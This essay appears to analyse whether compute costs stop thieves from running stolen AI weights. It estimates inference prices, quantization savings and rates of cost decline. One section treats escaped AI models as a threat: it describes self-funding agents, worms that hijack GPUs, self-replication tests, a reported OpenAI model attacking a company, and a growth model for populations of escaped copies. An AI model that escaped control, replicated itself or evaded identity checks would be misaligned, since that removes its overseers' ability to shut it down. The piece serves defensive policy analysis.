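A small group with a copy of the weights and a server still needs software that divides the model among several chips and carries out each layer's calculations exactly as the developer designed them. Free software does most of this for popular open-weight models. A model stolen from a closed developer comes without public instructions, and RAND's 2024 study lists knowledge of the architecture among the few things a thief needs. Lack of skill is therefore a bigger obstacle to using stolen weights than open ones, at least if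 the thief took only the weights.

AI is weakening this barrier. A stolen model can't help with its own setup until it is running, but the group can ask another model for help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best models could complete software tasks that take about an hour more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. The report dates from late 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Companies can train their own models to refuse such requests, but they can't control an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. Once the stolen model is working, it can also help make itself faster and cheaper to run.

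For the most dangerous uses, carrying out the attack is probably harder than running the model. Puri points out that a group with the design of a virus still needs a laboratory to make it, and suggests that governments identify and protect the materials and data that AI-assisted attacks depend on. These measures work even if the group needs little computing power and the weights are no longer secret.

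### Models that must find their own hardware

Fortune (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had reached the open internet and attacked another company. A model that gets out of a test environment may still run on its developer's computers, in which case the developer can shut it down. To keep running after that, it would need a copy elsewhere, using computing power that someone pays for or that is used without its owner's knowledge.

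At Nebius's prices, the server with eight H200s costs $43.20 an hour, or about $378,000 a year. With six copies of a trillion-parameter model working on each server, the bill grows as follows:

| Copies working at once | H200 chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | $378,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1,300 | $63 million |
| 100,000 | about 133,000 | $6.3 billion |

Joining many servers together would let each chip handle more copies, so a well-organised population could pay several times less for computing. But it would have to rent large clusters, which are easier to notice than scattered servers.

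Escaped copies would have to earn this money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that earns enough to cover its computing, storage and fees, and uses any surplus to set up another copy. In the example above, each of the six copies must bring in $7.20 an hour. That is a low wage for work as good as a skilled programmer's, though the copy also has to find customers and get paid. An agent has no legal identity, so it would have trouble using a bank. According to the paper, such agents will probably depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Governments would then have a fairly small group of businesses to regulate, but some of these will be in countries that don't cooperate.

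A smaller escaped model could more easily get the computing power it needs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports experiments with a model that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting one such GPU, an H100, from Nebius costs about $39,000 a year. The paper estimates from sales and prices that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory. A model that took over machines with these GPUs would pay no rent, but most of the chips belong to owners who use them and may notice when an expensive machine slows down.

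Some current models can also set up a copy. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents on an isolated network had to get their own model running on a second machine and check that it answered. A frontier model needs several linked chips with far more memory, so fewer machines could hold it.

Making one copy doesn't mean that a population will grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model from ecology to work out when it would. In each period, the population tries to gain more computing power, and it also loses members that run out of money, lose access or get shut down. It grows only if:

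*p* > μ ÷ κ

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new members per existing member after a success, and μ is the share of members lost each period. If a success adds one new member for every two existing members, and a tenth of the members are lost each period, more than 20 percent of attempts must succeed.

When members work separately, the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. When they cooperate, a larger population is more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size. Below that size the population dies out, and above it the population takes off. A simple version of the relationship is:

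*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × *N*^(−*a*)

where *N* is the number of members, *p*₁ is the success rate of one member alone, and *a* measures how much cooperation helps. The next table uses made-up values, with *p*₁ at 5 percent, *a* at 0.05 and κ at 0.5:

| Members lost per period | Success rate needed | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 31 |
| 15% | 30% | about 450 |
| 20% | 40% | about 9,800 |

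With these values, doubling the losses raises the critical population about 300-fold. Customer checks could therefore matter a great deal even if they catch only some of the copies, because each account a provider closes adds to the losses. More capable AI lowers the critical population, though the effect is weaker in this example. If one member alone succeeds 10 percent of the time instead of 5, the last critical population figure falls by about two thirds, to about 3,300.

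Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, not a forecast. It assumes that κ stays constant however large the population gets, as if computing power never became scarce, which removes the barrier at issue. 100,000 copies of a frontier model would need about as many chips as a major AI company's data centre holds. The copies would compete for those chips with the richest companies in the world, so growth would slow long before they reached that number, unless they found a way to run on less computing power.

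The objection that large rentals attract notice is therefore much stronger against a growing population than against a small group. A growing population needs more than one server, and most of the proposed checks would cover it once it used thousands of chips. But a handful of copies could survive without growing on a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and they would be as hard to exclude as a small group of people. The harm they could do would depend on what a few copies can achieve.

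Customer checks also have to work when the applicant is an AI model. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can open a cloud account and pass a simple identity check, because a model that can do this could gain access to financial services that would otherwise exclude it. Checks designed to catch human fraudsters may need to become stricter for this reason alone, regardless of the size of the rental.

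## How fast the computing barrier falls

The chip counts and rents in the last two sections are for late 2026 and will change. Caesium-137 decays at a fixed rate, but the cost of running an AI model depends on chip prices, software and demand. The rate at which that cost falls has to be estimated from market data and may change.

The cost of running a given model file falls as chips get cheaper, developers store each number in fewer bits, and software uses the hardware more efficiently. The cost of a given capability, such as a certain score on a science test, falls much faster, because companies keep releasing small models that can do what only large ones could do before. Cheaper chips help a thief who has an old file, but better small models don't make that file any cheaper to run. They make it less valuable, since the thief could often download a replacement for free.

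Open-weight models offer the best evidence on both costs because their hardware requirements are public and any company can sell access to them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect competition between sellers to keep prices close to the cost of the GPUs, whereas the price of a closed model also includes whatever profit its developer can make.

### The same file

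The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. The 8-bit version needs eight H200 chips, while the 4-bit version can run on four of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide for users of vLLM, a free program for running models.

Half as many chips sounds like half the cost, but newer chips are more expensive to rent. The table uses the prices that Nebius introduced in October 2026, with the slightly newer B300 in place of the B200:

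| Version of Mistral Large 3 | Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Eight H200s | $43.20 |
| 4-bit | Four H200s | $21.60 |
| 4-bit | Four B300s | $38.00 |

The guide doesn't list the middle option, but four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory and the 4-bit weights fill only about 340. Lower precision alone halves the rent. Moving to newer chips then cancels most of that saving, because each generation of chip is larger and more expensive than the last. A newer chip also produces more tokens per hour, so it lowers the running cost for anyone with enough work to keep it busy. It does much less to lower the entry cost, which is what matters to a thief with only a few tasks.

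Lower precision saves a lot of memory, but the saving is limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, takes up only 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it would fit on four H200s, which rent for about $3,600 a week, half the rent for a model of that size at 8 bits. Halving the memory again would mean using 2 bits per number, which loses more accuracy. The vLLM project already warns of slightly worse results on images at 4 bits, and it recommends the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 3 for texts of more than 64,000 tokens.

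Software can lower the running cost without changing the weights. When a model generates text, the chips usually spend most of their time reading the weights from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights fewer times. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

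Sharing the hardware among many users saves far more. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for a rack of 72 linked chips running Kimi K2.6, the time in milliseconds to write a thousand tokens for each of *B* users is about:

868 + 0.5 × *B*

Answering one user takes 869 milliseconds. Answering 870 users at once takes 1,303 milliseconds, one and a half times as long, so each token takes about 1/580 as much computing time. Published token prices therefore understate the cost for a thief with few tasks.

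Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize research at Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They find that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of computing. If "six times faster" compares steady exponential rates, as their other examples suggest, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year (the sixth root of 13), or roughly 35 percent.

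List prices for a given model have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 list prices, many from archived web pages, and found that the price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This is probably a poor guide to what a thief would pay, because list prices leave out discounts and a company whose costs fall can keep the savings. A thief who runs the stolen model on rented or purchased chips would benefit directly from cheaper hardware.

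### The same capability

Roodman and Bye measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a newly released OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

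The cost in that example fell faster than the average of 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors match it.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues found a 5- to 10-fold fall a year between April 2024 and November 2025 among the models that offered the best score for their price. Among all models, the fall was a little over half as large. The fall also varied by score, at 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score.

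Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. After allowing for cheaper chips and for competition lowering the profit margins on closed models, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, which they define to include better training data and more efficient model designs. Most of these improvements come with a new model, so they don't help someone running an old one. Lower profit margins don't help a thief either, because a thief doesn't pay the developer's margin.

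Zhu, the main dissenter, estimates that the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 59 percent, after adjusting for the quality of all the models on sale and not just the cheapest at each level. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when new models arrived, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu did not establish that the price of completing a task fell, but this is weak evidence against Roodman and Bye because it relies on a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses and covers few of the cheapest models in their data.

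All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, which can overstate how capable new models are. If the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, it can reach an old score cheaply without being as capable as the model that first reached it. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in price under two of Zhu's three methods. The true rate for useful work is therefore probably slower than the 13-fold average, though how much slower is unclear.

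The clearest sign of falling entry costs is that people can run strong models at home. A 2025 Epoch AI estimate, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models (of at most 40 billion parameters) that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Puri's finding that small models caught up with mediocre large ones within about a year is consistent with this estimate.

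For hacking, the delay is similar even without the limit to one GPU. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined measure of cyber capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Someone who stole a closed model for hacking in early 2026 would have had an advantage for only part of the year.

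Falling inference costs are also the best answer to Ord's argument that growth in inference will keep stolen weights expensive to use. Jean-Stanislas Denain made this point in a reply to Ord, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If costs fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 in inference today would cost $500 in two years. Most of that saving comes from switching models, so it weakens Ord's claim that advanced capabilities will stay out of reach but supports his conclusion that stolen weights may lose value.

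A model with a smaller file can need more computing to run. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and runs on four GPUs, according to *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released*, a page from the hardware seller VRLA Tech. It uses all of those parameters for every token, whereas Mistral Large 3 uses only 41 billion of its 675 billion. Medium 3.5 therefore needs less memory but about three times as much calculation per token, which suits someone with a few questions but not someone who wants to serve a million customers.

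### More chips and more demand

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Their figure counts only new chips, so the total in use can grow at a different rate.

The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its raw computing power. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Newer chips also have faster memory, which measures of raw computing power don't capture.

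These figures measure supply, and they don't show that running a model has become cheaper. If the number of chips doubles while demand triples, the price can go up, and that may be happening. In its work on the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that companies process has been growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models. If the comparison holds, Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive while everyday users move to small ones.

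A thief with a stolen frontier model would be in the expensive part of that market. The cost of running the same model can also go up for a year or two, even if the long-run trend is down. Nebius raised its GPU rents by as much as 21 percent in October 2026, and the blogger Martin Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

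The growing supply of chips still matters to a thief who needs many of them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. A population of 100,000 escaped copies would need about 133,000 H200s, enough to attract attention today. As the supply grows, the same population would use a smaller share of it and compete less with other users.

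A state under export controls benefits from growth in chip supply only to the extent that it can get the new chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, and 72 percent to the United States. If China kept its share and its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in another year, one percent of its domestic chips could run about 129,000 copies of a stolen model instead of 28,000, regardless of prices. The November 2026 export rule is partly meant to prevent that.

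### How long a hundredfold fall takes

The formula for when spent fuel drops below 100 rem per hour also works for any cost that halves at a steady rate. Suppose running a stolen model costs a hundred times what a thief can afford. The cost must halve log₂(100), or about 6.6, times before the thief can run it. That would take about 13 years if the cost halves every two years, or about five years if it halves every nine months.

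Those two halving times are only illustrations. Nine months happens to match the doubling time for chip sales, but that is a measure of supply and can't stand in for a price. The next table replaces them with rates from the published estimates:

| What gets cheaper | Annual fall | Halving time | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model (Zhu) | 7 percent | 10 years | 66 years |
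| Computing in general (derived from Roodman and Bye) | 35 percent | 19 months | 11 years |
| The same file, fast estimate | 2.7-fold | 8 months | 4.6 years |
| The same quality per token, across all models (Zhu) | 40 percent | 16 months | 9 years |
| The same score, two years after a model first reached it (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 5 months | 3 years |
| The same score at the best price (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months | 2 to 3 years |
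| The same score, on average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3 months | 1.8 years |

The fast estimate for the same file multiplies the 1.5-fold fall in the price of computing by Li's 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of computing power. This estimate favors the thief, because it assumes that newer chips don't cost more for being better at inference, and because the two gains may partly overlap. A thief who also moved from 16 bits to 4 would cut the cost by roughly another three quarters, but only once. The 66 years in the top row reflects how little list prices have moved and is useless as a forecast.

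The same file would therefore realistically take about 5 to 11 years, while the same capability would take about 2 to 3 years if the benchmark estimates are right. A thief who couldn't afford to run a stolen model on the day of the theft would usually do better to wait for an open-weight replacement than for cheaper chips, since few people would still want the old file by the time it became affordable to run.

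The computing barrier is stronger in one respect than its rapid decline suggests, because it doesn't have to last long. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears 6 to 12 months after the theft, the stolen file gives the thief an advantage only until then. Over that period, the cost of running it falls by between a fifth and two thirds, which isn't enough to help a thief who can afford only a hundredth of the cost. The radiation from caesium falls by only about 2 percent in a year, but it has to protect plutonium that stays useful for thousands of years.

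The argument fails if no replacement appears. For example, companies might stop releasing open-weight models that can help design biological weapons, or governments might require them to stop. A stolen model would then stay valuable while the restriction lasted, and the 5 to 11 years would be the relevant figure. Distillation could shorten that wait if the thief can run the stolen model even briefly.

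### Newer models that cost more to run

The computing barrier can be higher for each new frontier model than for the last, since the new model may be larger and may write more tokens for each task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles.

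If prices fall at the rate for computing in general, a model that costs three times as much to run as its predecessor takes about two and a half years longer to fall to the same price. One that costs 18 times as much takes nearly seven years longer. Someone who always wants to run the newest model at its best would find it increasingly hard to afford.

Most of that increase seems to come from longer reasoning, since Zhu found that the average list price per token for tested models on sale rose only about 7 percent a year. A thief can avoid much of the extra cost by letting the model reason less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with constant spending, scores on GPQA Diamond still improved at about half the usual rate. Progress on tests of mathematics and software engineering depended less on higher spending. So a thief with a fixed budget would still get a better model each year, though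 not that model's best performance.

The entry cost of a new frontier model may hardly be changing. Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power used for training at about fivefold a year since 2020. By a common rule, the ideal number of parameters grows with the square root of that computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. But the ratio of actual to ideal size has been halving about every 15 months, as Ruiloba Portilla found. Together, these rates imply that models grow by about 28 percent a year:

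√5 × 0.5^(12 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.28

If hardware gets 35 percent cheaper at the same time, the minimum cost of running the newest model falls by about 16 percent a year. A small rise is just as plausible, because most developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes and growth in training seemed to have slowed by late 2025. But these figures give no reason to expect the entry cost to rise fast enough to keep out a group that can already afford a server.

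Closed models seem to cost more to run than the open models that trail them. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much. It guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost and that half of OpenAI's price is profit. On that guess, GPT-5.5 costs OpenAI about $15 per million tokens, nearly four times what Kimi K2.6 costs Moonshot. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Kimi K2.6 is eight points behind GPT-5.5 and close to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A thief who stole GPT-5.5 to get that eight-point lead would pay roughly four times as much per token as someone running Kimi K2.6. The extra cost would be serious for a company with millions of customers, but small for someone who only had a hundred questions to ask.

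### Who gets a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a falling cost can spread old capabilities and still leave the richest companies ahead. Their paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is mainly about training. It combines the price-performance of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms to determine how much performance a given investment buys.

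When that efficiency improves, more groups can afford to train a model of a given standard, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. Each group can also train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A company with a very large budget therefore tends to reach each new capability first, even as its older capabilities spread to everyone else.

The access effect appears to be fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If computing also gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, the cost of training falls about ninefold a year. At that rate, a theft that saves $1 billion in training costs today would save about $12 million two years from now, compared with about $60 million at the fourfold rate Ord used.

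The same reasoning applies to running costs. Suppose a new model can carry out a dangerous task with $1 million of inference, and a criminal group has $1,000 to spend. The cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about three years if it falls tenfold each year and about four and a half at the slower 4.7-fold rate. In the meantime, the developer and other large investors can find out what the model can do and prepare for its spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those investors to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, and governments to use the time to develop defences.

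Pilz, Heim and Brown list industrial espionage among the other ways capabilities can spread. Theft removes the delay caused by the cost of training, but not the delay caused by the cost of inference. If the group with $1,000 stole the model, it still couldn't afford to run the million-dollar task at first. If the task took only $500 of inference, the group could carry it out as soon as it had the weights and a server. The Firefox attacks, at about $1,000 each, are much closer to the $500 task. Defenders probably had six or seven months before open-weight models caught up with the closed ones, and a theft could have removed most of that time.
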